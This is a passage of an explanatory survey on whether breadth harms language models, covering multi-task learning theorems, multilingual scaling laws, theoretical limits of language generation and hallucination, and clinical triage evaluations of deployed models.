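The theorem generalizes this example. For any β below 1, and for sufficiently many tasks with few examples each, no learner that has only the data can guarantee a better rate than it would get from the target's own examples alone. But a learner that also has a ranking of the tasks by their usefulness to the target can make the excess error arbitrarily small. An approximate ranking is often enough. When β is 1, the learner doesn't need a ranking, because pooling all the data is close to optimal for every task at once.

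The original proof worked only for small datasets, so it remained possible that more examples per task would let a learner tell useful tasks from useless ones. In *When More Data Doesn't Help*, Hanneke and Xu (2026) show that the impossibility holds for datasets of any size. But their construction needs at least n^(nβ/(1−β)) tasks, where n is now the number of examples per task. With β = 1/2 and ten examples per task, that is ten billion tasks, which Hanneke and Xu concede is hardly realistic. They also note that pooling is nearly optimal when there are very few tasks compared with the examples in each. The range in between remains an open problem.

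Neither theorem implies that adding tasks must do harm. Both compare a learner that knows how its tasks are related with one that doesn't, and neither comparison includes a specialist. A broad learner can always match the rate of a learner trained on the target alone by ignoring the other data. The theorems do rule out a guarantee that the extra tasks will help. However, developers of general-purpose models know some of what the uninformed learner in the theorems doesn't, such as that a paediatrics textbook is closer to triage than a cookbook is. When two tasks need different answers, a language model can often infer from the prompt which task the user has in mind.

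### Interference between languages

The most thorough experiments on whether tasks compete in practice concern languages. In 2020 Alexis Conneau and colleagues described what researchers now call the *curse of multilinguality*. As *Cross-Lingual Sentiment Misalignment* (2026) summarises it, adding languages to a model of fixed size at first helps languages with little training text, but eventually makes the model worse at each language. *TabiBERT* (2025), which introduces a model for Turkish, cites a study that found the effect across 10,000 models and 250 languages as a reason to build models for a single language or language family. The models in that study were tiny by current standards, with about 45 million parameters.

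Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, put numbers on the curse. They carried out 774 training runs with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters and more than 400 languages. Their measure is the *loss*, a penalty that is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. For a model with N parameters, trained on K languages with D tokens of text in each, they fitted

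loss = L∞ + A · K^0.11 / N^a + B · K^(−0.04) / D^b,

where L∞, A, B, a and b are positive constants. The middle term represents limited capacity. Quadrupling the number of languages raises it by about 16%, so languages do compete for parameters. The last term represents limited data, and quadrupling the languages lowers it by about 5%, because text in one language also teaches the model something about others.

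A developer can cancel the loss of performance by spending more. According to the fitted law, the cheapest way to cover four times as many languages without getting worse at any of them is to use 1.4 times as many parameters and 2.74 times as much text in total, which is 32% less text per language. The computation for training rises by a factor of about 3.8. Four separate models, each covering a quarter of the languages, would take 4 times the computation and 4 times the parameters. So at this scale breadth has a price, but the developer can pay it in computation instead of errors, and it comes to slightly less than the price of separate models. (The calculation assumes equal amounts of text in every language and no repetition, which is unrealistic for languages with little text.)

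Language pairs vary widely around the average. Longpre and colleagues compared models trained on one language with models of 2 billion parameters trained half on that language and half on another. The second language helped if the bilingual model needed less than twice as many tokens in total to reach the same loss, and interfered if it needed more. Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese helped one another, and English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages. Urdu and Pashto had significant negative transfer with every other language. On a scale where negative scores mean interference, pairs with the same script averaged −0.23 and pairs with different scripts −0.39. The group measured 80 pairs directly and estimated the others from related training data.

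How much one language helped another was almost unrelated to how much the second helped the first, with a correlation of −0.11 across all pairs. Hanneke and Kpotufe's theory allows for this kind of asymmetry. Because of it, a developer can't assume that two related tasks will both benefit from joint training.

Many experiments on the curse of multilinguality fix the total amount of training, so adding a language also takes text away from the others, and the two effects can't be told apart. Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, separated them by training models of 1.1 billion parameters on English and 29 other languages. When the total was fixed at 100 billion tokens, raising the share of English beyond about 40% made the model worse at the other languages. When they kept 90 billion tokens of the other languages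 and added English on top, English could make up 60% of the data without noticeable harm. The models had the same number of parameters in both experiments, so the harm came from the missing text and not from the presence of English.

They also increased the number of languages from 25 to 400 in models of 3 billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens, 40 billion of them English. The loss on English was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 languages. The average score on English benchmarks fell from 50.1% to 49.6%, well within the margin of error of about 1.9 points.

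This is strong evidence against the idea that every added task must make a model measurably worse, but the test was mild. Each language's share of the non-English text followed the amount available on the web, so the hundreds of rare languages received very little training and can't have taken up much of the model's capacity. When the group gave rare languages more weight, the loss on English rose from 2.675 to 2.707, which means the model gave the correct next token about 3% less probability on average. The change in benchmark scores was again within the margin of error. Foroutan and colleagues attribute the remaining harm to limited capacity and to the poor quality of much of the text in rare languages, rather than to the number of languages as such.

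The order in which the models learned languages didn't matter much in the end. Models that learned them in stages temporarily got worse at the earlier ones, then recovered. English benefited from starting first only because the model then saw more English text overall.

Results from *post-training*, the stage in which developers teach a finished language model to carry out tasks, also point to capacity. *English is Not All You Need* (2026) reports experiments with Qwen-3 and Gemma-3 models on mathematical reasoning and API calling (producing correctly formed requests to other software). Performance generally improved or held steady as the number of training languages grew. The one clear exception was the smallest Qwen model, with 0.6 billion parameters, which improved on API calling until training covered four or five languages and then declined slightly. The versions with 1.7 and 8 billion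 parameters didn't decline.

It isn't certain how far these results carry over to medicine. Texts in two languages describe the same world, so much of what a model learns from one is useful in the other. Triage and tax law have less in common, though both require a model to understand a written case and apply rules to it. However, the fitted law predicts that the capacity penalty shrinks as models grow, and the leading general-purpose models are far larger than any in these experiments.

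### When the specialist wins

Longpre and colleagues also compared training a model for a single language from scratch with taking a multilingual model and continuing to train it on that language. With 2 billion parameters, the model that started out multilingual did better at first, but the one trained from scratch overtook it after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. The researchers do not explain why, and they caution that a different multilingual starting model would change when this happens.

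So the specialist performs better here, but only with a huge amount of data on its one subject. As with the pharmacy scale, outside assumptions lose their value once data are plentiful, and a model with 200 billion tokens of French gains little from training on other languages. With less data, prior training on other languages was an advantage. For a rare emergency with a few dozen recorded cases, this result favours a model that starts with broad knowledge, provided that the knowledge is relevant.

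Specialist models can also do better when a developer builds them as parts of a larger system. *Cross-Lingual Sentiment Misalignment* describes 2024 work by Terra Blevins and colleagues, who trained separate expert models for different languages. These experts outperformed jointly trained models across 16 languages. That supports Goldfeder and colleagues' view that sharing all parameters is wasteful. It doesn't support the claim that breadth worsens performance for the system as a whole, because the system still covers all 16 languages.

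A hospital choosing between products can't apply such results directly, because the experiments compare models of the same size or with the same amount of training, and commercial products aren't matched in this way. The developer of a general-purpose model may have spent thousands of times as much as the maker of a triage tool, so its model could be better at triage even if learning other subjects has made it somewhat worse at triage than it would otherwise be. The triage tool could equally be better because its maker had access to good emergency records, in which case a general-purpose model trained further on the same records might catch up. To find out whether breadth itself does any harm, someone would have to train two models of the same size on the same triage records, add other subjects to the training of only one, and test both on new patients.

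## Must a model that can say more also say more that is false?

The answer is often yes if "more" means a larger share of one set of truths. In 2024, computer scientists proved that a learner shown only true statements usually can't produce a model that can output every true statement and no false ones. This result comes closest to the theorem Floridi wanted, because it shows a direct trade-off between this kind of breadth and correctness. But this breadth is different from a model's scope.

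### Producing new truths from examples

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, set the problem up as a game. A *language* is any infinite set of strings, such as all the true sentences about some subject. The learner knows a list of candidate languages. An opponent secretly picks one of them, K, and reveals its members one at a time, in any order, as long as every member appears eventually. After each example, the learner must output a string that the opponent hasn't revealed, and it is never told whether that string is in K. The learner succeeds if, from some point on, all its outputs are in K.

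Suppose the strings are integers, positive and negative. The candidates are "all integers" and, for every integer i, "i and everything above it". A learner that always outputs a number larger than any it has seen is right every time, although it may never find out where K begins.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a single method succeeds on every countable list of candidates, meaning any list that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. At step t, the learner looks at the first t candidates and crosses out those missing any of the examples. From the rest, it keeps each candidate that lies wholly inside every remaining candidate before it on the list. Each kept candidate therefore lies inside those kept before it, and the learner outputs a new string from the last one. Any candidate listed before K that doesn't contain all of K is eventually crossed out, because the opponent must eventually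 reveal a member of K that it lacks. Once those candidates are gone and the learner has reached K on the list, it always keeps K. The last kept candidate is then K or a part of K, so the output is true.

The smallest of the nested languages may cover only a small part of the target language K, and the learner may have to keep moving to languages that cover even less. Kleinberg and Mullainathan asked whether every learner that stops making errors has to give up breadth in this way.

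### Why full coverage fails

Suppose the learner now produces a model after each example, and the model can output many different strings. The model has full breadth if these strings are exactly the members of K that the opponent hasn't revealed. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) proved that for most of the interesting collections of candidates, no learner in a very large class can achieve full breadth, even eventually.

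The integers show why. The opponent reveals 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. K could be "0 and above", so at some point the learner's model has to leave out everything below 0. The opponent then reveals −1 and goes back to the positive numbers. Now K could be "−1 and above", so at some later point the model has to leave out −2 and everything below it. The opponent then reveals −2, and so on. Every integer eventually appears, so K was "all integers", but the model kept leaving out infinitely many of them and never settled on the full set. A learner that included −2 earlier would have failed if K had been "−1 and above".

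More generally, if a model has full breadth, anyone who can check which strings it is able to output can compare them with the candidates and identify K. The computer scientist Mark Gold showed in 1967 that, for many collections, no learner can identify K from true examples, and Dana Angluin worked out in 1980 exactly when it is possible. Every candidate needs a "tell-tale", a finite set of its members that doesn't fit inside any smaller candidate contained in it. "All integers" has no tell-tale, because any finite set of integers also fits inside "i and above", where i is its smallest member.

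The 2024 proof covers models for which a program can decide whether a given string is a possible output. This includes every model that writes one token at a time. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024), a sequel by the same three researchers, removes this condition and shows that full breadth without error is possible if and only if a learner could identify K. The result also holds when the examples are drawn at random from K rather than chosen by a malicious opponent.

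### Weaker coverage and better data

The impossibility depends on how much coverage is required. If the candidates are "all positive integers" and, for every i, "all positive integers except i", full breadth is impossible. But a model that covers every number above n after n examples misses only finitely many members of the target set K, and it makes no errors once n reaches i. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* calls this approximate breadth. It is still impossible for many collections, including the regular languages, which are among the simplest in computer science. If the learner must eventually stop changing its model, approximate breadth is no easier than full breadth.

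Another measure gives a much more favourable result. With the members of K in a fixed order, the *lower density* is the share of the first n members that the learner is guaranteed to output at some point in the game, as n grows. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's method can have a density of zero. *Density Measures for Language Generation* (2025) introduced a learner that eventually stops making errors and still has a density of at least 1/8. *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2025) raised this to 1/2 for every countable collection.

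No learner can guarantee a density above 1/2, because the players take turns and the opponent can reveal about half the strings before the learner gets to them. This limit holds even if the learner knows K from the start, so by this measure a learner that doesn't know K can eventually stop making errors without losing any breadth. Kleinberg and Wei also let the opponent hide part of K forever. If the revealed part has a density of α, the learner can still reach α/2.

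This is consistent with the impossibility because density counts everything the learner outputs over an endless run. In the integer game, −2 becomes safe to output once the opponent reveals −3, so the learner can still include it later. A model frozen before then has to leave −2 out or risk an error.

A learner could also cover medicine well on average but output almost nothing about one group of diseases. Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, therefore require good coverage in every sufficiently large region. When the strings lie along a line, some collections force this local density to zero, but one learner achieves the best possible result for every candidate at once. When each string has two or more coordinates, as in the lists of numbers that represent text inside a language model, a learner that does best if K is one candidate may have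 to do worse if K is another. This resembles the trade-off that the cost claim requires, but the loss is in coverage, because every learner in the comparison eventually stops making errors.

Kalavasis and colleagues show that full breadth without error is possible for every countable collection if a teacher also reveals strings outside K and labels them as false. In the integer game, the learner assumes "all integers" until the teacher labels some number false, and then looks for the point where the false numbers stop. Kalavasis and colleagues take this result as theoretical support for post-training in which people mark a model's wrong answers. The proof assumes that the teacher eventually labels every false string, which no team of reviewers could do for a chatbot.

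None of the positive results gives a time by which the learner will have stopped making errors. *No-Regret Language Generation* (2026) describes a countable collection in which K contains every string outside some unknown exceptional set. For any deadline, the exceptional set might be exactly the strings that the learner outputs before then. A learner that provably stops making errors can therefore still be wrong in each of its first million outputs.

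### What errors can buy

Tolerating more errors does not always let a learner cover more, so correctness and breadth do not always trade off along a curve. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) showed this in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* by letting a learner keep making errors forever at a limited rate. ("Hallucination" is the usual name for a plausible but false output.) They constructed a collection that a learner can handle with no errors after some point, but only with a density of zero, and no error rate, however high, raises the density above zero.

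They also proved that the two limits can be independent, with no trade-off between them. For any error rate above zero, say 10%, and any density up to 1/2, say 30%, there is a collection for which some learner achieves both. No learner can get below 10% errors on that collection, even if its density is close to zero, and none can get above 30% density, even if it errs constantly. These collections are uncountable, so most of their languages have no finite description. For countable collections, Kleinberg and Wei's learner reaches a density of 1/2 and makes no errors after some point.

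A trade-off between accuracy and breadth does appear when the learner must meet deadlines. In *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation*, Ganju, McVoy and colleagues (2026) rank strings by importance and count the string ranked i within K only if the learner outputs it by step D(i). They prove that for some countable collections, if a learner eventually stops making errors, its counted strings have density zero, whatever the deadlines.

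Suppose the candidates are the powers of 2, the numbers whose only prime factors are 2 and 3, the numbers whose only prime factors are 2, 3 and 5, and so on, together with "all positive integers". The opponent reveals only powers of 2 for a very long time. A learner that must avoid errors can output only powers of 2, since K may contain nothing else. But if K is "all positive integers", the learner misses the deadlines for 3, 5, 6 and 7. The opponent then reveals a few multiples of 3, stays within the second candidate for a very long time, and continues through the series in the same way. The cautious learner misses nearly all of K, because each of the smaller candidates is a vanishing fraction of the integers.

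A learner that occasionally risks a false output does far better. Ganju and colleagues give one that reaches the maximum density of 1/2 while the share of its outputs that are wrong shrinks towards zero, whenever the deadlines grow faster than linearly in i. If D(i) is i², the number of errors after t steps must be at least of the order of √t, which is about a thousand in a million outputs. So in this game a model that must cover a lot by a deadline has to make some false statements, but the necessary share can be very small and falls as the run gets longer.

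### One language or many domains?

A hospital that asks about breadth usually wants to know whether a model that also handles tax and translation is worse at triage. The nearest result comes from *On Union-Closedness of Language Generation* (Hanneke, Karbasi and colleagues, 2025), which proved that two collections of candidates can each have a successful learner while their union has none. This never happens in standard classification, where the union of two learnable classes of rules is also learnable.

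*Language Generation in the Limit: Noise, Loss, and Feedback* (2025) describes two collections of languages, A and B. Each language in A contains all the integers from some point upwards. Each language in B contains zero, all the negative integers and any set of positive ones. The learner can count upwards for A and downwards for B. If K may come from either collection, the opponent reveals positive numbers in order until the learner outputs a higher one, which it must eventually do in case K is in A. The opponent then leaves that number out of K, reveals zero or the next negative number, and continues upwards. Repeating this forces infinitely many errors, and the finished language belongs to B.

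The example shows that one learner can't always replace two, but it is a weak argument against general-purpose models. It requires at least one of the collections to be uncountable, because merging two countable collections gives another countable collection, for which Kleinberg and Mullainathan's method works. And the learner fails only because it isn't told which collection K comes from, whereas a nurse who types a question about triage has already made that clear.

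In all these theorems, full coverage depends on whether the learner can use examples to tell the candidates apart, not on how many subjects K covers. If the only candidate is the set of all true sentences in every science, the learner knows K from the start and can cover all of it without error. In the integer game, full coverage is impossible even though the game concerns a single trivial subject.

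Many safety-critical uses don't require breadth in this sense either. A triage model has to give each patient one acceptable urgency level, but it doesn't need to be able to output every true sentence about emergencies. Kleinberg and Mullainathan extended their theorem to prompts, where the learner has to complete a given opening correctly, which is closer to what a hospital wants. Coverage matters more when a doctor asks for every possible cause of a patient's chest pain. An overcautious model might omit a rare cause and a less cautious one might invent causes, but the same trade-off applies to a model built only for cardiology.

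### Facts that appear only once

The learner's goal in the game does not involve probabilities, but developers pretrain language models to match the probabilities of real text. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala showed in 2024 that this pretraining goal itself leads to false statements. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) generalised the result. The generalised result applies to *base models*, which have had pretraining but no post-training, and holds even if the training text contains no errors.

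Suppose there are V true strings and F plausible false ones. Someone tests whether the model can tell them apart, using true strings half the time, as often as they occur in text, and false strings picked at random the other half. The test counts a string as "judged true" if the model gives it a probability above 1/F. Let m be the share of strings that the model misjudges. Then

rate of false outputs ≥ 2m − V/F − δ,

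where δ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the strings it judges true and how often those strings occur in real text.

The proof splits 2m into two parts: how often text contains true strings that the model misjudges, and the share of false strings that it judges true. Each false string judged true has a probability above 1/F, so their total probability is at least the second part. Real text's probability below this cutoff equals the first part, and a calibrated model puts about the same probability there. At most V/F of this probability can fall on true strings, and the rest falls on false strings.

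Birthdays illustrate the bound because no pattern connects a name to a date, and each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The share of facts seen once matters because a method due to Alan Turing uses it to estimate how often the next fact will be one the model has never seen. With a billion training examples and perfect calibration, the correction terms in the theorem lower the 20% by only about one percentage point.

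A developer can escape the bound by giving up calibration. Kalai and colleagues describe a model that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise outputs "I don't know". It never makes a false statement, so errors are "inevitable only for base models". They attribute the errors that survive post-training largely to benchmarks. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses scores higher than one that admits uncertainty. They propose that benchmark instructions state a penalty for wrong answers. If a wrong answer loses nine points and a right one earns one, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 90%.

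The bound can make adding subjects look more harmful than it is. Suppose a base model answers only questions about facts that appear many times in its training data, and its developer adds a subject where half the facts appear once. If a tenth of all questions concern the new subject, the lower bound for the whole mixture rises from about 0% to about 5%. The model may still answer the old questions as accurately as before, and in that case the extra false statements are all about the new subject.

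### A ceiling for each task

Majumdar's reliability ceiling, the limit that missing information sets on a task, is the same for triage whether or not the model also writes poems. Majumdar divides the gap below a perfect score into a part that more context, such as a missing test result, could close and a part that no context could close, because people disagree about what counts as a good answer. Better document retrieval can narrow only the first part.

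Length can lower reliability further. If each step of an answer has at least a 1% chance of going wrong, and the model never recovers from a mistake, an answer of 100 steps contains an error at least 63% of the time. In this sense, a model that writes more also writes more that is false, but a specialist that writes long reports has the same problem.

Breadth enters Majumdar's theory only through training. The theory predicts that, when data are the bottleneck, the avoidable part of the loss shrinks in proportion to D^(−β), where D is the amount of training text and

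β = (μ − 1) / ν.

Here μ is larger when a few patterns shared across tasks account for most of what the model has to predict, and ν is larger when the strength of the shared patterns falls off quickly from the strongest to the weakest. Both depend on the whole mixture of tasks, so adding tasks could change how fast a model approaches its ceiling on triage. It is unclear whether learning would speed up or slow down, because Majumdar writes that a quick fall-off makes learning faster, but in the formula a larger ν makes β smaller and learning slower.

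The theory's predictions are more definite when a general-purpose model is trained further on one task. This training shifts capacity towards the patterns that the task uses and away from the rest, so the model gets worse at other tasks, especially unrelated ones. A hospital that had a model trained further on triage records would need to recheck whether the model could still translate for patients.

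## What changes when theorems about learners are applied to a deployed model?

The no-free-lunch theorems compare learners across all possible tasks, but a hospital buying one trained model wants to know how often that model will misjudge how urgently the hospital's patients need care. The theorems do little to answer this question, but the hospital can answer it by testing the model. The theorems become relevant again when the patients differ from those in the test, or when the model has to learn from examples in its prompt.

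### One model in one world

A fixed model that chooses between two answers is wrong half the time when its error is averaged over every possible labeling of its inputs. But only one of those labelings is correct, and the model's error rate on it can be anything from 0 to 100%. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (November 2026) measured this error for respiratory questions, using 150 responses from each of three models. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended care that was not urgent enough in 4.7% of its responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 9.3% and Grok 4.1 in 13.3%. All three are general-purpose models, so breadth alone can't explain why Grok 4.1 made this mistake nearly three times as often as ChatGPT-5.5. A law firm could use the same method to measure how often a model overlooks a price-increase clause in a contract.

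Such a test requires no assumption about how the learner produced the model. If a hospital draws 1,000 patients at random and the model gets 30 wrong, its error rate on patients from the same distribution is probably between 2% and 4%, whatever rule determines urgency.

Wolpert objects to using guarantees of this kind to draw conclusions about untested inputs without an assumption about which tasks are likely. But even a tiny doubt that coin tosses decide the labels is enough of an assumption, because if they did, the chance of 30 or fewer mistakes in 1,000 would be below 10⁻²⁰⁰.

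### A list instead of every conceivable task

No-free-lunch theorems average over all possible tasks, including one in which a patient is urgent if the record contains an even number of characters. A hospital can list the tasks it needs, such as assigning urgency levels and translating discharge letters, and the theorems don't limit how well one model can do on that list.

The list should also state how often each kind of case occurs. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (2026) tested six language models on 50 written cases and found an overall accuracy of 89.11%. Half of the cases needed immediate emergency care, so a rule that sent everyone to the emergency department would have scored 50%, but it would score only 5% in a clinic where one patient in twenty is an emergency. The models generally recognised the emergencies but more often confused cases for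 a routine appointment with cases for observation at home, so their accuracy in that clinic would probably be below 89%.

### Fewer errors, more harm

The theorems count all errors alike, but a hospital can't. Suppose two models each assess 1,000 patients, of whom 100 are emergencies, and a missed emergency is 50 times as bad as a needless trip to the emergency department:

| | Missed emergencies | Needless trips | Errors | Harm |
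|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 | 20 | 40 | 1,020 |
| Model B | 5 | 85 | 90 | 335 |

Model A makes fewer than half as many errors as model B, but it does three times as much harm if a missed emergency is 50 times as bad as a needless trip. A does more harm than B whenever a missed emergency is more than about 4.3 times as bad.

When some errors do more harm than others, learners are also no longer equal on average. That equality holds only for *homogeneous* measures of error, which favour no prediction in advance. Averaged over all tasks, a learner that always predicts "urgent" does 0.5 units of harm per patient, and one that always predicts "not urgent" does 25. The best learner on average therefore sends everybody to the emergency department, which would be useless in practice. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz, in *Meta induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, says that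 homogeneity is arguably too strong a condition.

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, graded medical advice by its potential harm. They based 100 cases on real questions from primary-care doctors to specialists, and three doctors rated each possible action in a case. A model could err by recommending a harmful action or omitting a necessary one. Among 20 language models and four clinical tools, the share of cases with potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors, and an exam in which a model only has to pick the right answer would miss most of these omissions.

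Doing nothing had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than for any of the models. The absolute figures may be too high, because the automatic grader often counted an action as missing when the model had only implied it.

### The model with its users

In the theorems, a model receives an input and its output is right or wrong, but the result of using a deployed model also depends on what a person types and what they do about the reply. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) used a randomised trial with 1,298 UK adults to measure how much this matters.

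Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the best course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Participants imagined themselves in a scenario, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

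When the researchers gave the full scenarios to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people using the models, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

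Information was lost in both directions between users and models. Depending on the model, a relevant condition came up in only 66% to 73% of the conversations. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found that 16 began with an incomplete description of the symptoms. The user added more later in only seven of these. The models suggested about two conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct, and the users' final lists were only slightly more accurate, at 39%. So people often failed to recognise the right suggestion.

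Standard tests didn't predict these failures. In several cases a model scored above 80% on licensing-exam questions about the relevant conditions, while its users scored below 20%. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with language models playing patients, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, but they did well in different scenarios from real people.

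The trial took place in 2024 with models that are now old, and nobody in it was ill. Newer models may be better at prompting users for symptoms they leave out. The trial also did not test whether the models' breadth caused the failures. A chatbot for medicine alone would also depend on what its users typed. A narrow tool could have a fixed questionnaire with a question about a stiff neck for everyone who reports a headache, but a hospital could also put such a questionnaire in front of a general-purpose model.

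Doctors can also lose information that a model gives them. In a randomised study of 101 physicians, Wu and colleagues found that AI help improved the physicians' treatment plans, but the plans still scored lower than those of many AI systems alone. The physicians often left out the model's good recommendations. Adding all of the model's recommendations to their own plans would have produced higher scores than either they or the model achieved. Users can also accept advice that they should reject. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports this in a trial where 46 physicians assessed skin conditions with a model whose answers or citations were sometimes wrong. A hospital therefore has to measure the reliability of its doctors and the model together.

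The software around the model also matters. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026) notes that the same version of GPT can have different instructions, tools and safeguards in ChatGPT, in the ChatGPT Health service and in the interface researchers use for automatic tests. In the study by Wu and colleagues, the four clinical tools, which look up medical sources before answering, did better than the leading general-purpose models. Their greater accuracy may come from this search rather than from their narrower scope.

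The format of a test can change the result. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) describes a partial replication with five other models. These models were right 63.6% of the time in an exam-like format and 70.1% of the time when the questions resembled patients' messages. The second format also left out the test's special instructions, so it isn't clear which change helped.

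### When the inputs change

The no-free-lunch argument applies again when a model receives inputs unlike those in its test. Many models can agree on every test case and disagree elsewhere, just as four different labelings of the last two kinds of oatmeal are consistent with the six known labels.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do equally well on test data from the training distribution. They trained an image classifier 50 times, changing only the random seed, which determines details such as the starting values of the parameters. Average accuracy was 75.9% on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points across the 50 models, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated photographs, with a standard deviation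 of 2.4 points. A model's accuracy on the ordinary photographs poorly predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

A larger classifier, first trained on a much bigger collection of images, had an accuracy of 55.5% on pixelated photographs. Across retrainings of its final stage, the standard deviation of its accuracy was 0.8 points on these photographs and 0.1 on ordinary photographs. It handled pixelation better than the smaller classifier, but the test data still didn't determine how accurate a particular copy would be on pixelated ones.

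The group found the same problem in models that detect diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. Ten models differed only in their random starting values for the last stage of training. Their performance varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. If a clinic switched to such a camera, its model might therefore do worse than another model with the same test score.

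D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases where the training data favour a wrong rule. For example, doctors sometimes mark suspicious skin lesions with ink, and one classifier learned to rely on the marks. With underspecification, a good rule fits the training data as well as a bad one, and the learner finds one or the other by chance.

Theorems about *domain adaptation*, the problem of learning in one setting for use in another, show what a learner needs in order to avoid such failures. Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, study three assumptions:

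- The inputs in the two settings have similar distributions.
- Some rule available to the learner makes few errors in both settings.
- The same input has the same chance of each label in both settings. (This is the *covariate shift* assumption.)

If either of the first two assumptions is missing, the other two are provably not enough for any learner that has no labeled examples from the new setting.

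Suppose a learner has records of adults only, and every adult with a heart rate above 120 is urgent. The threshold for infants might be 120 or 180. Both fit the adult records, so the learner produces the same model either way. For every infant with a heart rate between 120 and 180, that model is wrong under one of the two rules. If 30% of infants are in this range, the model gets at least 15% of infants wrong under at least one rule. It fails because adults and infants aren't similar enough, even though the learner could have access to both rules and the third assumption holds.

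A short calculation shows why the first two assumptions help. Let h be the trained model and r a rule that does well in both settings. When h is wrong about an infant, either r is wrong too or h and r disagree. Among adults, h and r can disagree only if one of them is wrong. So

error of h on infants ≤ error of h on adults + error of r on adults + error of r on infants + g,

where g is how much more often h and r disagree about infants than about adults. With an error of 3% for h on adults, errors of 1% for r in both groups and a g of 4%, the model's error on infants is at most 9%. In the heart-rate example, all the other terms can be zero while g is 30%.

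A common remedy is to give more weight to training records that resemble the new inputs. Ben-David and colleagues show that this is unreliable, because two tasks can look identical to the learner even though reweighting greatly improves the result on one and badly damages it on the other. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) proves that even under very strong assumptions, the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. However, most of these can be unlabeled records from the new setting, which are often cheap. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Crammer and colleagues, 2010) also considers learners with a few labeled examples from the new setting. A hospital that has labeled records of infants can avoid much of the problem by testing the model on them.

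The third assumption can also fail with text. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examines shifts in factors that a model can't infer from the text, and finds that these shifts can distort both its training and its evaluation. For example, patients who type "feeling faint" at a hospital near a chemical plant might need urgent care more often than patients who type the same words elsewhere.

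Recent models remain sensitive to changes that shouldn't matter. Wu and colleagues had specialists approve ten altered versions of each case. The alterations, such as an extra item of medical history, didn't affect the right advice, but every model did worse on the altered versions. In the test of ChatGPT Health, the odds of a different recommendation in borderline cases were almost 12 times as high when family or friends played down the symptoms, and most changes were towards less urgent care.

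Models with nearly equal scores can still perform very differently when conditions change. *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests of small open models on texts in their normal order and after thorough shuffling. On one task, Llama3.1-8B scored 100% and Qwen3-14B 98% in the normal order. After shuffling, Llama's score fell to 81% and Qwen's only to 95%. The two models differ in size and design, so this isn't underspecification of a single training procedure, but a buyer who saw only the first pair of scores would likewise be unable to tell which model would handle the change better.

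A wide scope doesn't necessarily make these shifts worse. A general-purpose model was probably trained on some text about infants, while a triage tool trained only on adult records was not. But a hospital can't tell which of its patients are unlike anything in the general-purpose model's training data if the developer doesn't publish that data.

### Learning from the prompt

A nurse might paste six past cases with their urgency levels into a prompt and ask the model to assign a level to a seventh. This is *in-context learning*. As *Understanding the Role of Training Data in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) explains, the model has to work out the rule anew for each prompt, without changing its parameters. The model is still a fixed function of the whole prompt, but it is also a learner with respect to the six cases, because it uses these labeled examples to make a prediction. The no-free-lunch theorems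 therefore apply to it again, and it needs an inductive bias that suits the nurse's rule.

Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) examined this bias in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* by giving GPT-3 models examples that fit two rules equally well. For example, the label might match both a sentence's sentiment and its punctuation. On new sentences where the two rules disagreed, the models strongly preferred sentiment. That suits most users, but if every urgent patient in a set of cases is both elderly and short of breath, the model's bias would decide which of the two it treats as the sign of urgency. Si and colleagues also tested ways to steer the choice, such as stating the intended rule in words. A nurse can do the same with a deployed model, but not with the learners in the theorems.

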